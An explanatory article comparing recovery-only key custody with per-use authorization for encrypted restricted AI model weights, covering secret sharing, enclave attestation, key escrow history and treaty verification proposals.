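# Recovery-only key custody versus per-use authorization of restricted AI models

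## Encrypted models, keys and the two kinds of custodian

An AI model is restricted if a law or agreement limits its use. For example, a treaty might let a government keep a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities but forbid using it against other countries. One way to avoid relying on trust alone is to encrypt the model and give the key, or part of it, to outside parties called custodians. Rules govern when custodians may use what they hold. The state or company that has the encrypted model and the computers to run it is the operator.

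Custodians can do two different jobs. They may hold a backup key and use it only if the operator loses its own or an agreed emergency occurs, or the operator may need their approval each time it runs the model. The choice affects what custodians can prevent, whether the model will run in a crisis, what custodians learn about its use, and how much access the operator must give foreigners. Writers on AI treaties have seldom compared the two jobs directly. The jobs are easy to confuse because the cryptography is largely the same for both.

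### What the encryption protects

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that a program combines with an input to compute an output. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial disk.

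Anyone with a readable copy of the weights, suitable chips and the comparatively small accompanying program can run the model without asking its developer. They can also copy it, pass it on, or train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. No one can practically recall the copies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, judges that it is not feasible to stop people from using models whose weights developers have already released openly, and aims only to stop large modifications through further training.

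Encryption scrambles the weights under a data key, typically a random 256-bit (32-byte) number. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted file format for language models, assumes an attacker who has the whole file and can copy it and analyze it with any available tool. Without the key, that attacker should still be unable to recover anything meaningful or use the model. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), on models shipped to small devices, also assumes that an adversary can easily get the encrypted file. It adds that the encryption should detect tampering, because otherwise an attacker might flip bits in the encrypted file, watch how the model's outputs change and work out the weights.

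Encryption does not keep the file from being destroyed, but the operator can easily guard against that by keeping as many encrypted copies as it likes in ordinary storage. Losing the key is far worse, because every copy becomes useless at once. A backup custodian protects against this loss. Custody covers the protection and distribution of keys, which *CryptoTensors* leaves outside its scope.

In practice, the operator uses two keys. It encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a wrapping key, and stores the wrapped data key beside the model file. *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (2025), a draft IETF standard for encrypted software updates, calls these the content-encryption key and the key-encryption key. To run the model, someone has to unwrap the data key and then decrypt the weights with it.

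This arrangement suits custodians because they hold only a short wrapping key, or a share of it, while the two terabytes of weights stay in the operator's data center. A custodian who stole the key would still have no model to decrypt. The parties can also replace the custodians by wrapping the same 32-byte data key under a new wrapping key, without re-encrypting the model. However, former custodians who had kept the old wrapping key and an old wrapped copy could together still recover the data key.

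Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that running the model requires full access to the weights. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but they judge them too immature for models of this size. The weights therefore have to be readable on the operator's own premises while the model runs. If the operator can copy them from memory, it never needs the key again, and the custodians no longer control access to the model. The same is true if a readable copy survives from training. The guide suggests either destroying such copies once the encrypted version is ready or training the model inside protected hardware from the start.

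### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer meant to keep its contents from the machine's owner. Code inside can decrypt the weights and run the model, while the operating system outside cannot read the enclave's memory, and the usual tools for inspecting a running program do not work on it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) names Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics processor with this feature and reports that the research organization RAND recommended in 2024 that developers decrypt weights only inside a verified enclave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that attacks on Intel's SGX enclaves have repeatedly succeeded. It finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between today's commercial products and ones that could resist a state with physical possession of the chips, which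 a state operator would have. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what the field most needs. Protecting AI systems with enclaves came fourth in importance, and a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for weights came eighth, which suggests that few of them regard the problem as solved.

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which device and software are running. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the program does, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has anchored in the chip. A custodian on another continent can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program its own experts have audited. Attestation can also cover the model. In the design of *Trusted Model Environment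 for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave signs a hash of the weights together with a nonce, a number used once so that nobody can pass off old evidence as new. Once the evidence is verified, a key service can send the decryption key in a form that only that enclave can open, a step known as key release. Attestation can establish that the approved program is running the approved model on a genuine chip, but not why the operator wants to run it.

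### Splitting a key among custodians

A single custodian with the whole wrapping key could lose it, sell it or surrender it under threat. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, spreads that risk by setting a k-of-n threshold, so that any k of the n custodians can recover the key together but fewer than k cannot. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) explains that the secret becomes the constant term of a randomly generated polynomial. Each custodian then receives one point on the curve.

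A 2-of-3 example needs only a straight line. Let the secret be 7, and let the random slope be 3. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The first custodian receives f(1) = 10. The second receives f(2), which is 13 and so becomes 2, and the third receives f(3), which is 16 and so becomes 5. Whoever dealt out the shares then erases the secret and the slope.

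Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can find its value at zero. The first and second compute 2f(1) − f(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The slope cancels because it is added twice and subtracted twice. The second and third compute 3f(2) − 2f(3) = 6 − 10 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The first and third can find the same value with a slightly longer calculation.

The first custodian alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and since the dealer picked the slope at random, all eleven remain as likely as before. A single share therefore contains no information about the secret, so no computer, however fast, can extract it. This is a stronger guarantee than ordinary encryption gives a file. Real systems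 replace 11 with a prime number large enough to hold a full-length key, and higher thresholds use curves with more terms (a 3-of-5 scheme needs a quadratic).

A higher k makes it harder for a model's custodians to collude, but it also makes recovery more likely to fail when custodians are absent. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation*, which concerns industrial plants that want to pool figures without revealing them, sets k equal to the number of plants. Recovering a plant's secret then requires every plant, so no smaller group can collude to recover it, but a single missing plant also prevents recovery.

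Plain secret sharing also gives the custodians control over only the first use of the key. Once k of them combine their shares, whoever sees the result has the whole key and no longer needs them. That may be acceptable for recovering a lost key, but not if the custodians are supposed to approve later uses as well. One remedy is to combine the shares only inside an enclave that then discards the key. Another is threshold decryption, which the industrial scheme uses for its pooled totals. Each party contributes a partial decryption, and nobody ever assembles the key. Even with threshold decryption, the operator's side receives the unwrapped data key, so it still needs an enclave that will not retain that key.

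### One test for two roles

A state might keep one restricted model in its own data center and split the wrapping key into shares held by five custodians from five different countries, any three of whom can act together. You can't tell from that description alone which of the two jobs the custodians have.

One question settles it. If every custodian falls silent, can the operator still run the model?

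If the state can run the model without the custodians, this is recovery-only custody. The state's own key service holds a complete wrapping key and uses it daily, while the five shares sit in safes abroad, so the custodians might hear nothing for years. If the state cannot run the model without the custodians, this is per-use authorization. No complete key exists on the state's side. Each use begins with an authorization request from the operator to the custodians, and the enclave gets the key only after three of them approve.

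Recovery-only and per-use custodians could hold identical key shares. The difference is whether the operator can also get the key without going through them. The threshold, which tends to get most of the attention, is therefore a poor guide to how much power custodians have. Even a five-of-five threshold places no limit on daily use if the operator has its own working key.

The test concerns what the operator is able to do, so a legal duty does not change the result. A treaty may forbid a state to run the model without foreign consent, but if the state holds a working key, its custodians still serve only for recovery, and the ban must be enforced by other means. The test is harder to apply to a license, a signed permission that expires after a set time or amount of computing. If the custodians stop responding, the operator can keep running the model until the license expires.

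### Locked models and joint approval in treaty proposals

Model locking is the proposal that comes closest to having an outside body hold a model's key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that only authorized chips can decrypt and run the model. An oversight body, such as a national regulator, a treaty organization or a consortium of safety evaluators, would issue the keys for any release beyond those chips. A stricter version would require several parties to decrypt the weights jointly.

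Under the silence test, locking a model to authorized chips counts only partly as per-use authorization. Researchers on those chips can train and test the model without asking anyone, so a silent oversight body would block only the model's release elsewhere. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that locking therefore does not prevent misuse by the laboratory that trained the model. They estimate that the remaining research will take one to five years, since the chips themselves would have to change.

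*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. It suggests that such chips could require joint approval, in the form of a license signed by all or a majority of a set of governments. They could also refuse a specific action until the authorities had signed for it. This amounts to per-use authorization, although the example given is a training run rather than the use of a finished model. The report also describes a nearly opposite arrangement, in which a leading developer places its model on chips that another state controls and gives that state "irrevocable private black box access". The recipient could then run the model no matter who stopped responding, and the safeguards would have to be in place beforehand.

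A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), considers giving states a mutual veto over one another's AI development or deployment. The simplest form would let each bloc disable much of the others' computing power. Aarne and Petrie say a narrower veto, over new kinds of training run or large new deployments of existing models, would be harder to implement. They do not expect states to use a veto regularly. Its value would be in giving bargaining power to states that had fallen behind, which is a different purpose from checking each use on its merits.

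None of this is close to operation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected most of the verification methods they surveyed to need years of research first. In April 2026 Ansari gave joint cryptographic approval of training runs the lowest of four feasibility grades, "speculative", and noted that no prototype existed. Ansari also lists the question behind the silence test, what should happen when a signatory does not respond, as an open design problem.

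The more recent *Beyond Training* (September 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, points away from having treaty bodies approve individual runs. It describes licensing and off-switches that apply to each provider separately under domestic law, with an international agreement that harmonizes them but does not run them directly. Its examples are loose arrangements such as the Hiroshima Process and the network of AI safety institutes, so it is weak evidence about what a binding treaty with its own custodians could do. But there is also no working example to compare, since as of December 2026 no frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is known to be in the care of international custodians of either kind.

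## Custody for recovery only, step by step

Because a spare key that nobody uses can fail unnoticed, much of the work in recovery-only custody is checking the key. In the earlier example, the state has five foreign custodians, any three of whom can act together.

### One key from creation to replacement

The safest place to generate the wrapping key is inside an enclave or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The device splits the key into five shares, encrypts each one so that only its custodian can read it, and passes the working copy to the operator's key service. Each custodian then stores its share offline, in a safe or a module of its own.

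Even experts lose key shares. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an online election, as Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Decrypting the result required key shares from all three trustees, and one of them, Moti Yung, had lost his. Yung co-authored a well-known 1995 paper on keeping shares safe. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. It decided to repeat the vote with a 2-of-3 threshold, which lets any two trustees decrypt the result. An operator that lost the only key to a model would have to repeat the training.

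A lower threshold helps only if custodians discover losses while enough shares remain. Suppose each share has a 5 percent chance per year of becoming unusable, independently of the others. After ten years without checks, each share has a 40 percent chance of being unusable, and there is a 32 percent chance that at least three of the five are, which makes recovery impossible. If the custodians test every share once a year and replace the bad ones, recovery fails only when at least three shares go bad in the same year, which has about a 1.2 percent chance of happening over ten years. The 5 percent figure is invented, and a war could destroy several shares at once, but annual testing makes a large difference.

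An attacker can also steal shares slowly, taking one this year and two more over the next four years, and still end up with the key. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995), the paper Yung co-wrote, proposed renewing the shares periodically without changing the secret. With weekly renewal, an attacker must steal enough shares within the same week.

The 2-of-3 example from the previous section shows how renewal works. The secret was 7, the line was f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11), and the shares were 10, 2 and 5. The custodians now add a random line that equals zero at x = 0, say 4x:

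new f(x) = 7 + 7x (mod 11)

The new shares are 3, 10 and 6. The first and second custodians compute 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, which is still 7 modulo 11. A thief who combined the first custodian's old share with the second's new one would get 2 × 10 − 10 = 10, which is wrong. In the full protocol, every custodian contributes a random line and they all add the sum of these lines to their shares, so no single custodian knows the total change.

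The protocol works only if custodians erase their old shares and an attacker controls fewer than half of the custodians in any one period. In a 3-of-5 scheme, that allows for two compromised custodians. Custodians with correct shares can restore a lost share without learning its value. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a design for key custody, treats renewing shares and replacing custodians as routine maintenance, but requires authorization for each change. Custodians who keep their shares offline could hardly renew them weekly, but they could do it at the annual test.

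When an agreed emergency occurs, three custodians check the request and bring their shares together, preferably inside an enclave. The enclave rebuilds the wrapping key, unwraps the data key and sends it to the operator's new key service. Everyone should then treat both keys as exposed, because extra people and machines have handled them. The operator generates a new data key, re-encrypts the weights and distributes shares of a new wrapping key. At one gigabyte per second, re-encrypting two terabytes takes about half an hour. Anyone who had obtained the old data key could still open old copies of the weights.

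### Recovery with the operator and without it

There are two ways to build such a backup. In assisted recovery, the custodians can restore access only together with the operator. In independent recovery, a quorum of custodians can open the model without the operator.

Assisted recovery adds a step at the start. If the wrapping key is 7, the device can write it as 4 + 3. The operator puts the 4 in a vault far from its data center, and the custodians receive shares of the 3. Even if all five custodians combined their shares, they would learn only the 3, and every possible wrapping key would remain as likely as before.

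Apple uses a form of assisted recovery for customers' iCloud passwords. Its *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes a cluster of hardware security modules that guard a backup record for each user. To recover the passwords, the user must log in, answer a text message and enter a security code that Apple never receives. Each module separately checks that the user has not exceeded the attempt limit, and the cluster releases the record only if a majority agree. After the tenth failed attempt, the cluster destroys the record. Apple has also destroyed the access cards that would have let its staff change these rules. A user who forgets the code and has no other copy of the passwords loses them permanently, and an operator that lost its part of a model's backup key would be in the same position.

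Independent recovery avoids that risk. The custodians hold shares of the whole wrapping key, so the backup still works if the operator's staff have died or its vault has been destroyed. They also need a copy of the encrypted weights, so someone outside the operator's control has to store one.

If the key and the encrypted weights are both abroad, three custodians can open the model whenever they agree to. A treaty can list the permitted reasons, but the cryptography doesn't enforce them. The operator might never find out, since the custodians could decrypt the foreign copy on foreign machines. Keeping every encrypted copy at home gives only partial protection, because the quorum would then need just one stolen copy to open the model.

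Microsoft's BitLocker, which encrypts the disks of Windows computers, shows how a backup key can give others access. Microsoft recommends that users store a recovery key on its servers in case they forget their password. According to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI*, the company gave the FBI the keys to three laptops in 2025, under a warrant in a fraud investigation in Guam. This was the first known case, though Microsoft says it receives about 20 such requests a year. The FBI probably could not have unlocked the laptops without the keys, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears*. Users can avoid this by keeping the recovery key on their own device, as Schneier (2026) points out in *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys*.

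For an operator that accepts independent recovery, the choice of custodians matters at least as much as the threshold. A court can compel one company more easily than anyone can compel three governments, but three allied governments may cooperate without being compelled.

### Checking that the shares open the real model

An operator that disliked the arrangement could give its custodians random numbers instead of real shares, and they might not find out until an emergency. Verifiable secret sharing lets each custodian check its share when it arrives. Herzberg and colleagues use Paul Feldman's version, in which whoever deals the shares also publishes a disguised form of the line.

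For the line 7 + 3x, the dealer can publish 2⁷ and 2³ modulo 23, which are 13 and 8. The first custodian, whose share is 10, computes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves 12 when divided by 23. It then multiplies the published values to get 13 × 8 = 104, which also leaves 12. The results match because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, and 7 + 3 = 10. A false share of 9 would have given 6 instead of 12. The second custodian, whose share is 2, multiplies 13 by 8 twice because its point is at x = 2. The result, 832, leaves 4, which matches 2².

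With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying each exponent until one gave 13. No known method can find it in a practical time on an ordinary computer when the primes are very large. The secret is safe only as long as that remains true, whereas plain secret sharing protects it against any amount of computing. Herzberg and colleagues note that a variant by Torben Pedersen keeps this stronger protection.

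Feldman's check shows that the shares fit together, but the number they produce might have nothing to do with the model. Verifiable encryption partly solves this problem. In *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms* (Camenisch and Shoup, 2003), the owner of a private key encrypts it for a trusted third party and proves, without revealing the key, that the encrypted message contains the private key for a particular public key. The third party's role can be split among several custodians. If the operator wraps its data keys with that public key, the custodians know that they can recover the private key needed to unwrap them.

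Neither method checks the weights themselves. A data key is a random number with no public counterpart to check it against, and the operator could have wrapped the wrong key or deposited a different model. The surest check is a rehearsal in which three custodians would send their shares to an enclave that had passed attestation. The enclave would rebuild the wrapping key, unwrap the data key, decrypt the deposited file and compute a hash of the weights. It would compare this with the hash reported by the enclave that runs the model every day, sign a pass or a fail, and erase everything else.

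Rehearsing a full decryption briefly assembles the whole key, and a flaw in the enclave could leak it. Custodians might therefore test their shares every year but rehearse a full decryption only when the model changes.

### Why backups go stale

A backup can fail even when every share is intact, because it may be out of date. Retraining produces new weights, which the operator would normally encrypt under a new data key. If the custodians' shares recover only the old data key, they can open only the old model. The same problem occurs if the operator changes its keys after a suspected leak and does not update the backup.

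One remedy is to keep the custodians' key constant and encrypt each new data key under it. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) describes this method while arguing against its use for police access. Whoever encrypts the data also encrypts the data key a second time, under the escrow agent's public key. An operator could do this with the custodians' public key for every new version of a model, without contacting them.

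Then only the second wrapped copy can become outdated. An operator might forget to make it and not notice in daily use, because the working key would still open the model. To prevent this, the software that loads the model could refuse any version without a valid backup record. The custodians would also need the current version of the program that runs the weights.

If the custodian key never changes, whoever steals it can open every version ever wrapped under it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, describe this as a question of granularity. Narrower keys limit the damage from a theft but require more frequent dealings with the custodians. For a model that its operator retrains a few times a year, a new custodian key for each major version looks manageable.

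### Who declares an emergency

The agreement has to specify which events permit recovery and who confirms that one has happened. A lost key is the simplest case because the operator itself asks for help, but an impostor could pose as the operator. The 1997 report warns that it is very difficult to verify who is asking for a key. Identity papers can be forged, and a thief with a stolen signing key can sign a convincing request. A supervisor in a small firm can verify requests because he or she knows the staff. One operator and five custodians could create similar familiarity by naming a few officials in advance and having them meet, and could confirm each request through an embassy. With assisted recovery, an impostor would also need the operator's part of the key.

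Custodians can confirm that a data center was destroyed by checking satellite images or visiting the site. Deciding where to send the key afterwards is harder. Locking a model to particular chips makes it easier to know where the model runs, as Scher and Thiergart note, but a bomb that destroyed those chips would destroy their keys too. Recovery would then need a wrapped copy of the data key that did not depend on the destroyed chips, and someone would have to certify the replacements.

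The collapse of the operator's government is the hardest case. There may be nobody to make the request, or two rival governments may both make it. Assisted recovery fails unless a successor finds the operator's part of the key. Independent recovery can still work, but someone has to decide whether the government has fallen and who has replaced it. If the custodians decide, they certify the reason for their own access. The agreement could leave the decision to a court or a treaty council instead.

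The custody arrangement could also rely on a timer that frees the custodians to act once the operator has missed a set number of signed messages. That removes the need for judgment, but an enemy could trigger the timer by cutting the operator's communications. Camenisch and Shoup's encryption scheme lets the owner attach a label to the encrypted key that states the conditions for opening it, such as an expiry date, and nobody can change the label without making the key unreadable. But people must still decide whether the conditions have been met, and a custodian that has recovered the key can still leak it.

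Independent recovery is useful after a government collapses only if someone outside that government needs the model to keep running. If the fear is that a rebel faction will seize the model, opening a second copy abroad does not help, but destroying the working key might.

### The key-escrow debate

Governments have tried to have third parties hold encryption keys before, for a different purpose. In 1993 the United States introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose master key the government would hold in escrow and release to law enforcement. The cryptographer Matt Blaze found several weaknesses in the system in 1994.

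The 1997 report, by Blaze and ten other specialists, examined the broader plan to make such escrow universal and concluded that key recovery makes systems inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use. The US government stopped pushing for escrow in 2000, under pressure from industry and some US allies. When the head of the FBI and the British prime minister again called for access to encrypted data, most of the same specialists replied in 2015 that such access would do even more damage than it would have in the 1990s.

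Much of their case depended on scale. The planned system would have served millions of users and more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, with hundreds of billions of recoverable keys. Recovery agents would have had to answer requests within two hours, at any time of day. A treaty covering a handful of models has none of these problems. Another objection, in the 2015 article, is that fast access would make it impractical to keep keys offline or split them, "as security engineers would normally do with extremely high-value credentials". Model custodians who have days to respond can do both.

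The objection about forward secrecy does not apply to model weights either. Forward secrecy means destroying the key to a conversation once it ends, so that someone who steals keys later cannot read it. Escrow prevents this because a copy of the key is kept. But an operator must keep the key to its weights anyway, since it needs to decrypt them for as long as it uses the model. The 1997 report accepts that owners may want recovery for stored data that they cannot reproduce, and the weights of a large model are close to impossible to reproduce.

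Other objections apply to a single key as much as to a billion. Any recovery system adds a second route to the data, which insiders can abuse out of ideology, greed or fear of blackmail. According to the report, this risk is more evident in international schemes. The stored keys also attract thieves, and the key to a restricted model would be worth far more than the key to an ordinary person's email. A custodian also keeps its power for years while its circumstances change. Abelson and colleagues imagined an agent that went bankrupt or sold itself to a competitor. For a state acting as custodian, the equivalent is a new government or a broken alliance.

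The 2015 article raises three questions about data passing between the United States and China: who would hold the keys, whether both governments could accept a single agent, and whether access would need the consent of both. Negotiators of a treaty on AI models would have to answer the same questions.

These remaining objections apply mainly to independent recovery. The 1997 report calls the owner's vigilance the first line of defense against misuse. Escrow for the police removed that defense by design, since the owner was not supposed to know about the access. Assisted recovery keeps it, because nothing can be opened without the operator. A state that wants a backup in case it loses its key, but does not want to give foreigners access, has good reason to choose assisted recovery and accept that it may fail if the state collapses.

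### A backup for the authority that approves uses

Per-use authorization does not remove the need for recovery custodians. An authority that approves each use signs its approvals with a private key, which it can lose. This is usually a small problem. The 1997 report says that nobody needs to recover a lost signing key, because its owner can cancel it and issue a new one.

That is true only if the machines can be updated to accept the new key. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes AI chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed license. The manufacturer builds the public key for checking licenses into the circuit, which makes tampering harder but prevents anyone from replacing the key later. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the matching signing keys, the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups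 in different places.

The two kinds of custody can therefore be nested. Some officials would use the signing key every day to approve uses, while other people, perhaps in other countries, would hold shares of a backup and act only if the signing key were lost. Enough backup holders acting together could rebuild the signing key even if it had not been lost, and then issue unlimited licenses. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one theft would not unlock them all. The backup also needs a threshold at least as strict as the one for daily approvals. Otherwise, anyone whose request the authority had refused could try the backup holders instead.

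## Approval for every use, step by step

Under per-use authorization, the state in the earlier example has no wrapping key of its own. Suppose it wants to run its vulnerability-finding model on the software that controls its power grid. Three of its five foreign custodians have to agree, and they need a way to release the key for one run without giving it to the state.

### One approval from request to erasure

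The operator starts a new enclave and sends the custodians an authorization request. The request lists the hash of the weights, the program that will run them, the purpose and the expected length of the job. A named official signs it with a key the custodians already know, so an intruder in the data center can't ask for the model in the state's name without stealing that key.

Each custodian answers with a challenge, a random 256-bit nonce that it will accept for only a few minutes. The enclave's hardware must include the challenge in the attestation it signs. Otherwise the operator could record the attestation from an honest run, change the program and send the old attestation again, which is a replay attack. Nobody can guess the challenge in advance, so an attestation that contains it must be newer than the challenge.

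Fresh evidence can still come from the wrong machine. The operator could run the approved program in a genuine enclave and pass its evidence to a second machine, which uses it to request the key for an altered program. To block this relay attack, the enclave creates a new key pair for each launch. The hardware signs the public key together with the challenge and the program's hash, and the custodians encrypt their replies to that public key, so the second machine can forward the replies but can't read them.

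One standard way to do this is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which works even with the small numbers used earlier. The enclave picks the secret number 6 and publishes 18, the remainder when 2⁶ is divided by 23. The first custodian, whose key share is 10, picks the secret number 5 and computes 18⁵, which leaves 3 when divided by 23. It adds this 3 to its share to get 13, which is 2 modulo 11. It sends the enclave that 2, along with 9, the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 23. The enclave computes 9⁶, which also leaves 3, because both sides have raised 2 to the power 30. It subtracts 3 from 2 and gets −1, which is 10 modulo 11, the custodian's share.

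The operator sees 18, 9 and 2 cross its network but doesn't see either secret number. It could work out the secrets by trial and error with numbers this small, but not with numbers of realistic size. It could also read the share by replacing the 18 with a number whose secret it knew, but the hardware's signature covers the 18, so the custodian would notice the change.

Before replying, each custodian checks the evidence against a policy that all the parties signed in advance. The chip's certificate must lead back to the manufacturer, which rules out a simulated enclave. The manufacturer must not have revoked the certificate, which rules out chips it knows are compromised. The hashes of the program and the weights must be on the agreed list, which rules out an altered program that writes the weights to disk. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, on running proprietary models inside enclaves, recommends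 that the parties also agree beforehand on permitted network connections and logging rules.

The custodians then vote. A custodian that agrees signs a hash of the whole request and sends its key share, encrypted for that enclave. Signing the whole request stops the operator from getting approval for a power grid job and using it for a different one. If the custodians don't want to send their shares, they can use threshold decryption and send partial decryptions instead.

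With three shares, the enclave rebuilds the wrapping key, unwraps the data key, decrypts the weights and runs the job. It then erases the shares, both keys and the readable weights, since erasing only the keys would leave a working model in memory. This full erasure prevents the operator from running a second job on the first approval. The custodians can't watch it happen from abroad, so they have to trust their audit of the program and the chip's ability to keep the operator out.

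The stated purpose is the hardest part of the request to check. If the request includes a hash of the grid software, the enclave can reject anything else. But power companies in other countries may use the same software, and a flaw the state finds in order to fix its own grid could also be used to attack theirs.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest, a draft open standard, already sets out much of this cycle. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside enclaves, released it as a developer preview in September 2026, with a software kit and a test suite. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains the need for the standard. Customers increasingly want to run valuable models on infrastructure they control, including clouds within their own country's borders, but once the weights leave the developer's data center, the developer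 has no technical means of enforcing its contract.

The manifest identifies the weights and contains a policy for releasing their key. The builder, which made the model, and a custodian both sign the policy. The policy lists the hashes of the approved programs and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the custodian also operates the key broker, the service that releases the key.

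The broker issues a single-use challenge. The machine's main processor then produces evidence tied to the challenge, the running program and a temporary public key. The graphics processor does the same if the policy requires it. The broker encrypts the model key for that enclave only if everything matches.

The broker also has to fix in advance which manifests it trusts. Otherwise a customer could write a permissive policy, sign it with its own keys and submit it with the request, and every signature would be valid despite coming from the wrong people.

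The custodian in this scheme makes its decision when it signs the policy. After that, the broker gives the key to any machine that meets the conditions, and no one considers what the machine is about to do. The published checks cover hardware and software, but not purpose. To use the scheme for a treaty, the parties would have to add the signed purpose and the votes of several governments. They would also have to review the approved program closely, because an enclave does not stop a program from exporting the weights if it has an approved function for doing so. Nvidia's guidance likewise says that sensitive deployments may need source-code review or an outside audit.

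Renewal gives the custodian some continuing control. The enclave must renew its authorization at a set interval or stop serving the model and wipe the key. With hourly renewal, the model would stop at most an hour after the custodian withdrew its approval. The Agentic AI Foundation article mentions two practical difficulties. The enclave needs a suitable clock, since an operator that controlled the clock could presumably slow it and postpone the deadline. A program can also record that it has wiped a key without clearing the memory that held it.

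*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running AI on customers' own devices, describes a simpler scheme that shows why the temporary key matters. A licensing server checks a device's attestation, then encrypts the weight key with the public key of that device's enclave. No other device can decrypt the weight key, which stops a customer from copying the model to unapproved machines. But if the device's key stays the same, the device could presumably store the encrypted weight key and decrypt it again next month. The server would then be approving the device rather than each use, unless the enclave also enforced an expiry date.

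### What OPAQUE tested on real chips

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. It also says two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds would help custodians, who approve a program by its hash and need to know that the code they reviewed produces that hash. These results are a vendor's claims about its own standard, and Siddique's article comes from the same company.

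The public demonstration proves less. Pogorelec reports that it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. In a similar example that Siddique ran for the article, the broker released the key when the program's hash was on the approved list and refused when he supplied a different hash. The example used no enclave and had no weights to decrypt.

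OPAQUE's public test suite has 91 cases at four levels: 32 for the manifest's signatures, 37 for the release of the key, 12 for control of the model while it runs, and 10 for the lineage of models derived from the original. All 91 pass, which shows that the code makes the right decisions about evidence the testers made up. The tests check the main processor's evidence against synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. The Agentic AI Foundation article calls the run a self-test rather than independent certification.

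A state that wanted to keep a restricted model would probably attack the chip rather than the broker's logic. If it extracted a chip's signing key, it could forge evidence with a valid signature, and the broker would accept it.

Model size is another gap. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 H100s. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that enclaves on graphics processors did not yet support work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. OPAQUE's reported test on an H100 is therefore good evidence that key release works on real hardware, but weak evidence that it would work for a model large enough to need a treaty.

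### One government, a majority or all of them

The proposal by Petrie and colleagues for sealed AI chips would require approval from all or a majority of a set of governments. A looser rule would accept approval from any one of them. In a k-of-n scheme, k custodians can unlock the model and n − k + 1 can block it by refusing. With five custodians, the three rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Custodians needed to unlock | Custodians needed to block |
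|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 5 |
| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| All | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1. Any rule that makes a corrupt approval harder therefore makes an unreasonable refusal easier by the same amount.

If approval from any one government is enough, the operator will ask the one most likely to agree. Such a rule stops only uses that every custodian would refuse, though it leaves at least one foreign government with a record of each request. If the operator's own government is one of the custodians, the rule stops nothing, because the state can approve its own requests.

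Unanimity gives each government a veto. That may suit rivals who would otherwise refuse to sign the treaty, but one government could use its veto to win concessions on an unrelated matter. A majority rule avoids this, but in a group of five, three close allies could approve everything one of them wanted.

The parties can prevent that by requiring custodians from each of two rival blocs to agree. If the wrapping key is 7, they can again write it as 4 + 3. Three custodians in one bloc receive 2-of-3 shares of the 4, and three in the other bloc receive 2-of-3 shares of the 3. Any two custodians from each bloc can then unlock the model together, but one bloc's three custodians learn nothing about the key on their own. This is stricter than an ordinary 4-of-6 rule, which would let three members of one bloc unlock the model with a single defector from the other.

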